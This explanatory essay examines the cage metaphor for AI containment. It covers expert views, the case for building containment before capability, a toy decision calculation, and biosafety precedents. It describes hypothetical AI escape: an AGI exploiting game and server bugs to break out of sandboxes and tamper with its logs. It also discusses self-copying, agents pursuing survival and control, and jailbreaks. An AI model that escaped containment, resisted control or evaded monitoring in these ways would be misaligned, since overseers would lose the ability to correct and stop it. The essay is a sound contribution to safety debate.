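# The cage metaphor for AI control: building containment before capability, and whether it can hold systems that learn

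## What does it mean to build the cage before the animal?

AI containment means limiting from outside what an AI system can reach or affect, while keeping the means to watch it and stop it. Writers on AI risk often picture containment as a cage and advise building the cage before the animal, meaning that the walls, monitors and off-switches for a powerful AI system should exist before the system does. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has also called for containment first.

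A commenter on an online AI safety forum liked a containment proposal because governments could act on it, and described it as "building the cage before you try to handle the animal". The commenter thought that policymakers are comfortable starting work on simple concepts years in advance, and that spending money on containment would not put any laboratory or country behind in AI in the near term.

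Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of modern AI, compared AI to a tamed grizzly in University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024). The bear becomes clever enough to leave its cage and take the fish its trainers use as a reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, develops the comparison to illustrate an argument from the theory of reward. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A trainer can teach a cub to behave by giving it fish, but the adult knows its own strength and can take the fish from the trainer's hands. It then has little reason to care what the trainer wants. The paper likens some present safety methods to putting a cage around the cub while it is too weak to overpower anyone. Nobody can know whether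 that cage would hold the adult, partly because nobody has yet seen a superintelligent AI.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and later won a Nobel Prize in physics, compares AI to a tiger. In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he says people today are like the owner of a "really cute tiger cub" and should worry unless they can be very sure that it will not want to kill them when it is grown. In Shanghai in July 2025, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, he said the owner has only two options, to train the tiger not to attack or to eliminate it, and added that eliminating AI is not possible. He was still using the comparison in September 2026, in NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*.

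These pictures differ more than they seem to. In the commenter's, the caged animal stays the same size. In Bengio's, the caged animal grows and the reward stops working. In Hinton's, the animal also grows, and the Shanghai version has no cage. These differences matter in practice because metaphors can shape policy agendas and laws, and speakers often use them without noticing, as *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* points out.

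### Order, means and growth

Someone who recommends a cage may be making any of three claims.

Building the cage before the animal means putting containment in place before capability. This is a claim only about timing. Someone who doubts that any cage lasts forever can still accept it, because a late cage is worse than an early one. Others may trust cages but see no need to build one until they know what the system can do, if containment is quick to build. The commenter's phrase "before anyone uses it" could mean before the system exists or only before people start working with it. A zoo can own a tiger for weeks before anyone handles it, so there the difference matters. AI developers handle a model from the first day of training, and testing counts as handling, so for them the two deadlines are nearly the same.

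The claim of means is that external limits can keep a system safe whatever it wants. A good cage holds a hungry tiger as well as a friendly one, so its keepers don't need to know what the tiger wants. "Wants" here refers to goals and need not imply an inner life. When a World Economic Forum interviewer raised consciousness at Davos in 2026, Bengio replied that he would avoid the word and that it is enough to understand that the systems have goals. Hinton's two options leave out the claim of means, because his tiger is safe only if its training has worked.

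The claim of growth is that limits built for a weak system will still hold after it has learned more. Hardly anyone states it outright, but developers assume it whenever they test a safeguard on this year's model and rely on it for the next one. The stories of the bear and the tiger cub are both warnings against it. The claim applies to training as much as to bars, and in Bengio's story the fish used as rewards also stop working.

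A developer could agree that containment is the right way to control AI and should come before capability, but reject the idea that the same cage will hold as systems grow. It would then conclude that it must rebuild the cage for every new model. Another developer could doubt that any containment will hold in the end and still want it early because it gives people more time. The value of that time would depend on how they used it.

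### Capability, alignment, containment

A locksmith can open most of the front doors on her street. That is her capability, which in AI means what a system is able to do, regardless of what it is inclined or permitted to do. Her upbringing and apprenticeship left her with no wish to burgle the neighbours. The counterpart in AI is alignment, which means making a system's own aims and dispositions fit what people want from it. The neighbours also have bolts, alarms and a police station nearby. These are containment, which means external limits, together with the means to watch and to stop. If the locksmith gets better at her trade, the bolts protect the street less well, even though she is just as honest.

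The meaning of "containment" varies somewhat. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists monitoring, alignment and containment as separate safeguards. It still makes sense to count monitoring as part of containment, because a wall that nobody watches can fail unnoticed. Other people use the word more narrowly, for the wall itself. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Bengio and Hinton, called in an open letter for "high-assurance containment" of AI models that can hack. The measures they proposed include airgapping, or disconnecting the model from the internet, as The Canadian Press reported in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). They also want an international body to set containment standards and record failures, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

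Animals are a tempting comparison because current AI systems learn. A thermostat follows a rule that an engineer wrote, whereas a spam filter that improves as people mark messages as junk is a learning system, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data or experience. Bengio drew the same contrast at Davos between older AI, which was programmed with rules, and today's AI, whose training he likened to educating a young animal. The trainers choose its experiences but do not know how it will turn out.

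Reinforcement learning is training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a numerical reward, much as a dog learns to sit when sitting earns it a biscuit. An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score best on some goal. A simple example is a satnav, which may send a lorry down a village lane to find the quickest route because its score leaves out the effect on villagers. Hinton sees a larger version of this problem in present AI systems, which he says mainly pursue whatever goal people give them rather than human well-being, as Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

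### Limits outside the system and limits inside it

A missing network cable is an external limit. It acts on the system's surroundings, so it would work just as well if the system's dispositions changed overnight, but it protects only the machine that lacks the cable. A model's refusal to explain how to make a poison is a limit that its developers trained into it. The refusal is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, mixed in with everything the model can do. It therefore goes wherever the model goes, including to computers its developers have never seen. An external limit fails when it has a gap or when someone in charge of it lets the system out, while a trained-in limit fails in situations that the training did not prepare the model for.

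Hinton has lately placed his hopes for safety in AI's own motivations. Fortune (2025) reports the tiger cub comparison alongside his proposal to give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would keep caring about people after it surpassed them.

A written instruction comes from outside the model, but it has only as much force as the model's dispositions give it. The Davos interviewer asked Bengio why companies could not simply give every model a rule against harming humans, like the laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Bengio answered that companies do this and it does not work, because the models take instructions in something like the way people do. Two instructions can also conflict, such as to make a lot of money and to obey the law, and it is unclear which one the model will follow.

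Bengio's own plan begins with a guardrail outside the system it checks. The guardrail would be a second AI system that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it above some threshold. People would set the threshold, as they do for the risk of accidents at nuclear plants. Later, the same technique would help train new systems with the inhibition built in. The guardrail is part of the cage, but it is also a learning system, so its reliability depends on its own training.

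Even careful writers conflate the two kinds of limit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* states that all the conventional locks tried on AI so far can be defeated, citing work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to disregard its training and instructions. Jailbreaks are evidence against trained-in limits, but they do not settle how strong a sandbox or an airgap is.

### What containment means from training to release

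Developers make a current language model in steps, and containment takes a different form at each of them.

Pre-training comes first. The model predicts the next word in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people, while the training procedure adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. It learns to continue a text as a person would, and so picks up a great deal of human knowledge and also, Bengio and his co-authors argue, human goals and bad behaviour. A model at this stage does little except produce predictions, so containment mostly means guarding the computers and the file that holds the parameters.

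Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks, people or a program score the results, and the procedure shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. Many of these tasks now call for an agent, an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, often with software tools. The model therefore acts on other software while it is still learning, and developers put it in a sandbox, a computing environment with limited or no connection to other systems and the internet. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's most advanced models now train with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes how the company monitors and stops them. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the job halts automatically, and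 a halt order cuts off a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months earlier, applies something like the claim of order to a single training run. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Testing begins during training and continues after it. Evaluators measure what the model can do, including dangerous skills, and how it behaves under pressure. To test hacking, the sandbox must contain realistic targets while keeping real ones out of reach. The company's own staff then begin to use the model, often to write code. OpenAI plans to test alignment and monitor behaviour closely at this stage. Containment is necessarily weaker by now because a coding assistant needs access to the code, so safety depends more on monitoring.

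Releasing a model gives outsiders access to it, sometimes hundreds of millions of people. A company that runs the model on its own computers still controls that access. It can filter requests, keep logs, suspend accounts and withdraw the model. OpenAI describes its aim at this stage as protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. A company that publishes the parameters for anyone to download gives up nearly all of this control. The downloaded model keeps its trained-in limits, but whoever downloads it can try to train them out.

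### Where the image misleads

Unlike a tiger, a model is a file, and any number of copies can run at once. Keepers who find the model in its cage therefore still don't know whether a copy is running somewhere else. A thief may have taken one, or the model may have sent one out. At Davos, Bengio worried that a system able to copy itself across many computers would leave people unable to "just pull the plug". Copying also helps the keepers, who can run one test a thousand times on identical copies and go back to last week's version if this week's turns out badly.

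A cub grows by itself to a known adult size, but AI systems become stronger because companies train them further and build larger successors, and nobody knows how strong they will get. The companies could in principle decide to slow this growth. Bengio says they race ahead because of competition between companies and between countries. He and his co-authors add that AI laboratories are deliberately trying to build systems skilled at AI research, which would then help develop their own successors.

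Finally, a zoo's tiger only has to be seen, while people build AI systems to repair programs, answer letters and book flights. Each of these jobs requires information to pass into and out of the cage. Even if a model is airgapped and somebody carries a program in for it to repair, the repaired program has to come out and run on somebody's computer.

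## Why build containment before the capability exists?

The case for early containment is a precautionary argument, which means that it recommends acting against a harm before anyone can prove that the harm will occur. It has four premises:

- Some of the harm that a powerful AI system could do would be permanent.
- Safeguards take years to build and test.
- Nobody can say reliably when a dangerous capability will arrive.
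- Testing a powerful system is itself dangerous unless the testers have already contained it.

If all of these are true, a developer that waits for the capability before starting on containment could end up with a dangerous system, years of work ahead, and no safe way to find out how dangerous it is. The argument holds even if disaster is unlikely, as long as the chance of disaster multiplied by the damage outweighs the burden of starting early. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an early start would achieve anything.

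### The broom and the genie

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, made part of this case in a lecture in December 1959. His best example of a learning machine was a program that played checkers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move, giving so many points for a captured piece and so many for freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest total. The program that interested Wiener also reviewed the record of past games and adjusted the points for each factor to fit the games that ended in a win. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reported that after 10 to 20 hours such machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. He concluded that their maker no longer had completely effective control over them, even though the maker had chosen every factor they could take into account.

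Wiener's main worry was speed. People can perhaps understand anything a machine does if they have long enough, but the machine may finish before they understand it, and by then criticism is too late to change anything. Human understanding of machines therefore has to keep pace with their performance. An off-switch does not solve this problem, because somebody must know when to press it. Wiener compared the operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

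Wiener came closest to saying that containment must come first in a remark on the sorcerer's apprentice, the boy in the fable who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. He wrote that if the boy had had to search his master's library for the right charm, he might have drowned before he found it. To be safe, the boy needed to have the charm before he started the broom.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied that September in *Science*, which had published Wiener's article. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the odd malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. If he is right, containment hardly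 needs to be a separate project, because writing the program properly is enough to control the machine.

In his article, Wiener had already dismissed the maxim as an attitude of "the man in the street". Samuel knew what was in the program better than anyone, but he allowed for intentions derived from the programmer's by rules, and those are enough to cause the trouble Wiener described. The bottle factory and the broom both do exactly what was specified, and the result would be the same whether or not they had wills of their own. Developers now also train their systems instead of writing out the rules, so what a system does is further removed from what they put into it.

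Samuel did not change his mind. In March 1981 he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani comments on an older, calmer paper of Wiener's, describing Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation as "almost paranoid" and his fears as "largely unjustified" (Samuel, 1981). Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, a sceptical look back at the exchange, likewise counts Wiener among the prophets whose predictions failed. Wiener had given no date for the machines' dominance, so the decades without it are stronger evidence against any urgency in 1960 than against his reasoning. They also show a risk of building early, since a cage designed in 1960 around a checkers program would have been little use for anything that came later.

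### No owl to practise on

The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with a fable that illustrates the case for building containment first. In *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*, a flock decides that life would be easier with an owl to help build nests, look after the old and the young, and watch for the neighbourhood cat. One sparrow suggests that they first think about how to tame an owl. An elder replies that taming an owl sounds exceedingly difficult and that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start with the egg. Most of the flock flies off to look, but two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming. They soon find that the elder was right about the difficulty, especially as they have no owl to practise on. They carry on, afraid that the others will return with an egg before they have a solution.

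The elder's reasoning is bad, because the difficulty of taming an owl is a reason to start sooner. But Bostrom does not suggest that the sparrows who stay behind are making progress. A third option would be to raise several owlets, study them, and get rid of each one before it grows too big. AI developers do something similar when they study small models before training large ones. The sparrows would still need somewhere to keep the owlets and a way to notice when one had become dangerous, so this option also requires containment at the start, though less of it.

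The fable supports having some means of control before the owl arrives, but it doesn't show which one. The one-eyed sparrow wants the owl domesticated, which corresponds to alignment, and no sparrow proposes keeping it in an aviary.

### Permanent harm

James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientists then at Cornell, Montreal and Louisville, wrote two papers on containing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs about as well as people at most cognitive tasks. The later paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), warns that many predicted scenarios allow no second chance. If a badly flawed AGI, or one hostile to human values, escaped, it could do immense damage before anyone had corrected the design.

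Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but does not share their fears about AI, expects it to become safe through repeated refinement, as cars and aeroplanes did. In remarks that appear in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he conceded that mistakes along the way may hurt some people but said they will not wipe out humanity. In a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he again compared AI to airliners, which he said took decades of fine-tuning to become as safe as they are. TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

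The editors' note makes the human toll clear, but it does not refute LeCun, who had conceded that people would get hurt. A better reply is that aviation could learn from its crashes because a crash kills only the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, it usually leaves wreckage for investigators, and the authorities can ground every aircraft of the same type the next morning. Nobody can ground a model that has sent copies of itself to unknown computers. Nor can anyone recall a file of parameters that thousands of people have downloaded, even if the model itself never rebels.

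LeCun's account probably fits most failures of AI systems, and building elaborate containment in advance for those would be wasteful. The argument for building it early assumes that some failures don't fit his account. Someone who thinks the chance of such failures is practically zero has no reason to accept the rest of the argument, and LeCun disagrees with Bengio and Hinton about that chance.

### Years of building and testing

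Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) argue in *The AGI Containment Problem* that it would be safer to develop containment now, even though AGI could be many decades away. Researchers would need time to fit containment into their equipment and ways of working, and starting early would let them check the result without pressure to get it perfect on the first try. Some problems require common standards, which take a long time to agree on. Software also generally goes through years of development and inspection before people trust it with anyone's safety.

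The following year, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws for well-known products for sandboxing and for virtualisation, which runs one operating system inside another. Every major product they checked had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. They also quoted Schneier's Law, a saying in the security trade that anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break. Outsiders have to find the flaws, and that takes time. If some of the flaws require changes to the design of ordinary software, finding them early gives researchers a chance to influence the next generation of it.

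LeCun's best-known objection applies to building containment this early. When a departing OpenAI researcher called in 2024 for work on controlling AI much smarter than people, LeCun replied that first "we need to have the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat, as Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reports. He has also compared worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI to worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920, nearly two decades before one flew. Nobody can make a design safe before it exists, and since engineers in 1920 could not have known which blade would crack or at what temperature, any rules they wrote would have been guesses.

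This objection applies most to safeguards that depend closely on the design of the thing they protect people from. Turbine blades are part of the turbojet, but a fire door works whether the fire began in a wastepaper basket or a fuse box, so an architect can specify one without knowing which it will be. Alignment is more like the blade, because it works on the inside of a particular system, while containment is more like the fire door. Babcock and colleagues aimed to design a container for systems with unknown motives and abilities, so they could begin without a finished AGI. Theory can also come well before the machines it describes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can solve certain problems, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic one.

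Containment depends partly on the system being contained. A container for a program that answers multiple-choice questions is little use for an agent that repairs software, and in 2016 few people foresaw that developers would give their most capable models a web browser and a set of tools. Babcock and colleagues asked for research into containment rather than strong containment of the AI of their day, which they thought needed only cheap measures.

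LeCun's current view is more specific than the line about the cat. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, but he thinks this will first take a few conceptual breakthroughs, which larger language models will not supply. He may be right about superintelligence, but the argument for early containment concerns any dangerous capability. The 400 or so scientists who asked for high-assurance containment in October 2026 were thinking of models that can hack. Developers have already built such models, so the complaint about a missing design no longer applies to them.

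### No reliable date

Babcock and colleagues argue that experts forecast technology badly, citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, and Lord Kelvin, who in 1896 had no faith in any form of flight except ballooning. Two famous mistakes don't prove much, since anyone can find examples of failed forecasts. Wiener's article contains one that was fairly accurate. He declined to guess when a machine would play master chess, but some of his friends expected it within 10 to 25 years. A computer called Belle earned the American master title in 1983, about 23 years after the article.

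Samuel's comments from 1981 are more useful evidence, although he meant them as criticism. They show that Wiener, who was well informed, overestimated computers in one respect and underestimated them in another. Samuel noted that Wiener, writing in the early 1950s, expected the automatic factory too soon because he underrated the difficulty of connecting computers to the physical world, especially of giving them sight. Wiener also thought computers were poorly suited to handling information, which became their main use.

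The precautionary argument is harder to make because forecasts can be wrong in either direction. If a capability arrives decades later than people fear, containment built now may be obsolete by then, and the money would have done more good elsewhere. The usual answer is that building too late is the worse error, because it may leave people with no way to contain the system, while building too early wastes some research. This answer holds only while early containment is fairly cheap, and it would not justify closing half an industry for thirty years because of a guess.

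Gradual growth in capability would help, because people could see it coming without a forecast, but that warning is enough only if it leaves time to build the safeguard. If the safeguard takes five years, two years' notice is too short. Babcock and colleagues describe this "soft takeoff" as one of two main possibilities, the other being a sudden rise once AI systems can improve themselves, and they report that experts disagree about which to expect. In their earlier paper, they pointed out that the first system with general intelligence might surprise its developers by emerging from a design for narrower tasks, in which case the developers would be running the experiment without suitable precautions.

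### Tests that need a container

The most distinctive part of the argument is about testing. Babcock and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary AGI whose only goal is a high score in Super Mario Brothers. It starts by running and jumping, then explores everything that affects the score. It finds bugs, which to the AGI are as much a part of the world as electricity is to people. Human players have already used bugs to skip levels and even to run their own code, which can set the score to the largest number that fits in the game's memory. After doing the same, the AGI might find that the machine running the game could record a still larger number, and look for a weakness there too. If it succeeded, it would have broken out of two restricted environments and received an enormous reward each time. It would then be running on an ordinary server, from which it might discover the internet and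 all the other games of Mario with low scores.

The developers in the story only meant to test a game-player. They would learn what the system can do and what it is after by testing it, but a test is safe only if they already know enough about both. Containment is meant to let them test safely before they have that knowledge. It also has to keep the results reliable, because a system able to alter its own logs could make the test worthless as well as dangerous. The developers would then lack accurate feedback, like Wiener's operator, who had sound muscles but no idea where his limbs were.

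LeCun told TIME that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, skipped the tests, put a thousand people on board and hoped that it didn't blow up. That is true, but jet makers have somewhere to test. They run the engine on a stand, and then a test pilot flies the aircraft over open country. The question is where AI could be tested in the same way. LeCun has also said that the worst that can happen is that nobody finds a good way to make the systems safe and so nobody deploys them. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* observes that, taken literally, this means there is no risk at all. His claim assumes that developers will hold back when they should and that the danger begins at deployment, whereas the Mario story is about what could happen before then.

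LeCun also objects that intelligence does not bring with it a wish to take over. He attributes that wish to social species with hierarchies, and offers the orangutan as a clever animal with no hierarchy and no desire to dominate. If he is right, the tests are less dangerous than they look. But the system in the Mario story has no wish to dominate either, and it leaves the game because it can score more outside. Babcock and colleagues infer that systems with many different goals, though not all, would seek to keep existing, pass their tests and control the test environment if they can, as means to those goals. How generally this is true remains open. In 2017 they added that even if the claim is false, it can serve as an upper bound on the difficulty of the problem. It is reasonable to design for such a bound, as engineers do when they plan for a flood larger than any they have seen, but it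 is not an estimate of how likely the problem is or how much to spend on containment.

### Too early to know, too late to change

LeCun's complaint about guesswork and Wiener's about lateness are the two halves of a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to say what to change. Once they know the effects well, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, a government could have written almost any rules for the few cars on its roads, but it could not have foreseen suburbs, smog and out-of-town supermarkets. Sixty years later it could see all of them, but people had already bought houses that they could reach only by car.

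Something similar may be happening with AI agents. A company that gives an agent access to its email, code and customer records soon arranges its work around that access. If the company then learns that the access was unwise, it has to rearrange the work again to remove it, and the staff will resist. Containment is easier for everybody if it is in place before people come to rely on the access, but it is also more likely to be wrong, since nobody yet knows which kinds of access will matter.

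Safeguards can become entrenched too. A standard that takes years to agree on also takes years to amend, and a company that has spent heavily on complying with it may defend it long after it has stopped being useful. Babcock and colleagues give the long lead time as a reason to start early, but it is also a reason to choose carefully which safeguards to start on.

Collingridge recommended that people act before they know enough to be sure, rather than wait, and choose the decisions that are easiest to correct. For containment, this means focusing less on how good the first design is and more on how easily people can replace it.

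### When waiting pays

Suppose that a dangerous system will arrive on an unknown date and cause a loss of 100 if nothing contains it. A containment design begun now will certainly be ready in time, but it has only a 0.6 probability of working because its designers are partly guessing. A design begun later, with better knowledge, has a 0.9 probability of working, but only if it is ready in time, which has probability *t*.

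Building now has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − 0.6) = 40. Waiting has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − 0.9*t*), where *t* is the chance that containment is ready in time, so waiting is better only if *t* is greater than two thirds. If *t* is 0.5, the expected loss from waiting is 55. If *t* is 0.9, it is 19, and waiting is clearly better.

The two-thirds threshold is the early design's chance of working divided by the later one's, so it changes with those estimates. LeCun's house cat argument supports lowering the early design's chance from 0.6. If that chance were only one in ten, waiting would be the better choice once *t*, the chance of being in time, passed one ninth. LeCun's remark that unsafe systems will stay undeployed supports setting *t* at 1, since developers who always wait for the containment can never be too late with it. Anyone who accepts either argument has good reason to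 wait, though Bengio's account of companies racing one another is a reason to doubt the second.

In the calculation so far, an early design is final. Suppose instead that the designers can revise it as they learn more, and that the revision is as good as the design they would have produced by waiting. Containment then works with a probability of 0.9 if the revision is ready in time, and 0.6 if it is late, because the first design is still in place. The expected loss becomes 40 − 30*t*.

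| Chance that the later work is ready in time | Wait | Build now, never revise | Build now, then revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| 2/3 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 9/10 | 19 | 40 | 13 |
| Certain | 10 | 40 | 10 |

Before counting the extra cost of doing the work twice, building now and revising later is better than waiting unless *t*, the chance of being in time, is 1. The advantage is 60 × (1 − *t*). When *t* is nine in ten, the advantage is 6, so the early design is worth having if it adds less than 6 to the total cost. The two-thirds threshold no longer applies, and the decision now depends on the cost of revision.

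Entrenchment restores a threshold for *t* above which waiting is better. If habits and standards formed around the first design limit the revised version to 0.8, that threshold is six sevenths, or about 86%. If they prevent any improvement, it returns to two thirds. A developer can reduce entrenchment by keeping the parts of a container separate and replaceable, and by setting review dates for its rules, as biologists in effect did when they relaxed their early restrictions on recombinant DNA. Starting early may also raise *t*, because a team that has built one container should build the next one faster.

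The table leaves out one argument against building containment early, which is that containment makes people more willing to take risks. A developer might hold back from training a dangerous system without a cage, but go ahead with one that works 60% of the time. In that case, the early design has raised the expected loss from zero to 40. The danger is greatest when the developer thinks the cage works 95% of the time, though starting early leaves time to find out the true figure. But a developer can know the odds and still accept them, particularly if most of the loss would fall on other people.

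### Containment before alignment?

People who want to start early still have to decide what to work on, since money and researchers devoted to containment are not available for work on a system's dispositions. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, has moved towards putting containment first. In his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he called for both containment and alignment. He argued that because a superintelligence could keep improving itself, people would have to keep containing and aligning it forever, and he had met nobody with a reassuring account of how to do this. To ease the problem, he proposed building systems for particular fields, such as medicine, and restricting their autonomy, so that there would be less to contain.

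In January 2026, Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman wrote on X that "containment has to come first", before alignment. Without containment, he said, alignment amounts to asking nicely, and nobody can steer something they cannot control. LatestLY's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Warns Industry Against Rushing AI Development* reported the post as a warning that the industry was blurring the difference between control and cooperation.

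Comparing alignment to asking nicely undersells it, because training changes what a system is disposed to do and a request does not. A better defence of Suleyman's case for putting containment before alignment is that people will make mistakes when they try to align a system, and can correct them only if they still control the system.

Babcock and colleagues had made that case in 2017. They agreed with the sceptics that containment is not a long-term solution, but valued it as a tool for developing two properties that might be. The first is value learning, in which a system learns what people value and acts to further it. The second is corrigibility, in which a system helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist. A system with both would not need a container. But experience with software suggested that developers were very unlikely to get either right on the first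 try, so until they did, they would need a container where systems could fail safely.

Suleyman and Babcock's group agree that containment should come first but disagree about how long it has to last. Babcock and colleagues treat it as temporary, so it succeeds if it holds until researchers solve alignment. Suleyman needs permanent containment for a system that keeps improving, and Microsoft's own plans make that harder. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) quotes him as saying that Microsoft, too, is pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, and that it should. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* reports that he has also promised to halt any system that could escape its makers' control, and that he called containment and alignment "necessary prerequisites"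 for releasing superintelligent tools. But if the danger begins with testing, containment has to be in place before testing starts.

Hinton would start by making AI care about people rather than by containing it. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that any capable AI agent will soon acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, so people should give up trying to dominate it. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton chose motherhood as the pattern because a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. The baby needs no cage because the mother cares about it. Hinton added that most superintelligent mothers would not want to get rid of the maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die.

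If Hinton is right that nobody can dominate a superintelligence, Suleyman's permanent wall will fail, but temporary walls could still be useful. Evolution took a very long time to produce maternal care, and nobody yet knows how to train it into a machine or tell real care from a good imitation. Researchers would have to try it on systems that might turn out not to care, and would want those systems contained. Hinton's claim is also about most mothers, not all of them. His proposal is a reason to spend heavily on alignment while the walls still hold, which is close to what Babcock and colleagues recommended.

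LeCun rejects the choice between building containment first and building the capability first. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says he wants systems that are controllable and safe by design, not through fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a language model's behaviour. In his design, hard-wired objectives would make it impossible for a system to produce an output that broke its guardrails, so safety would arrive together with the capability. But these systems do not exist yet, so by his own standard it is early to be confident about their safety. He also expects people to stay in charge even if AI systems become better than scientists at research. "We will still be their boss", he told Manyika, much as a professor directs students who may be cleverer. In 1960 Wiener considered a similar relationship, between a Roman slaveholder and his clever Greek philosopher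 slave, and thought that the slave must often have been the one giving the orders.

By September 2026 the dispute had extended to how Anthropic was training its model Claude. Anthropic had called for AI development to slow down, the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft had made similar calls, and Suleyman responded by warning about that training. Holmes reported this in *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?*, and the question in the title also raises a difficulty for Hinton's plan. A system that cares about people as a mother does might have to be much more like a person, which could make it harder to contain in the meantime.

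## Has containment-first worked for other dangerous technologies?

Geneticists, reactor designers, virologists and factory engineers have all had to contain something dangerous, and their experience gives some evidence about building containment first. Only the geneticists set out to have containment ready before the danger arose. The builders of the Windscale reactors in England added it late in construction because one senior scientist insisted. Laboratories and factories mostly improved their containment after people had fallen ill or died.

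### Weakened bacteria

In the early 1970s, Herbert Boyer of the University of California and Stanley Cohen of Stanford found a way to join DNA from different organisms in a test tube and have bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. They used *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the fear at the time that *E. coli* given the wrong genes could transmit cancer.

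In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and giving them DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses. The committee could not enforce the request, but researchers widely complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to start again. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead behind physical and biological barriers, that the barriers should be strictest at the beginning, and that a few experiments were too risky for any containment then available. They were guessing at the hazard and could measure it only by doing the work. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky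 on this difficulty: "how could one determine the reality . . . without experimenting".

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that set four grades of laboratory, from P1, an ordinary bench with careful habits, to P4, a sealed suite with airlocks, filtered air and a shower at the exit. The guidelines also set three grades of bacteria: EK1, the standard laboratory strain; EK2, a strain so weak that no more than one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory; and EK3, an EK2 strain whose weakness further tests in animals had confirmed. Researchers could trade one sort of protection for the other. To clone random fragments of primate DNA, for example, they needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2.

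Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, bred the first EK2 strain. He disabled its ability to make a chemical that its cell wall needs and that is rarely found outside a laboratory, so a cell growing in a drain or a gut should burst. Some early versions survived because they made a slime that held the cells together, and Curtiss had to remove that ability too.

Biologists called this biological containment, but it resembles the limits that AI developers train into a model. The bacterium carries its weakness with it, so people are still protected if somebody drops the flask. But Curtiss understood his limit much better than developers understand theirs. He knew which genes he had disabled and could count the surviving bacteria on a plate, whereas nobody can remove a dangerous skill from a model as cleanly as he deleted a gene.

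No epidemic followed. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists ran one of the feared experiments in a P4 laboratory. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The viral DNA was far less infectious in the bacteria than in the virus itself. The NIH then began to relax its guidelines.

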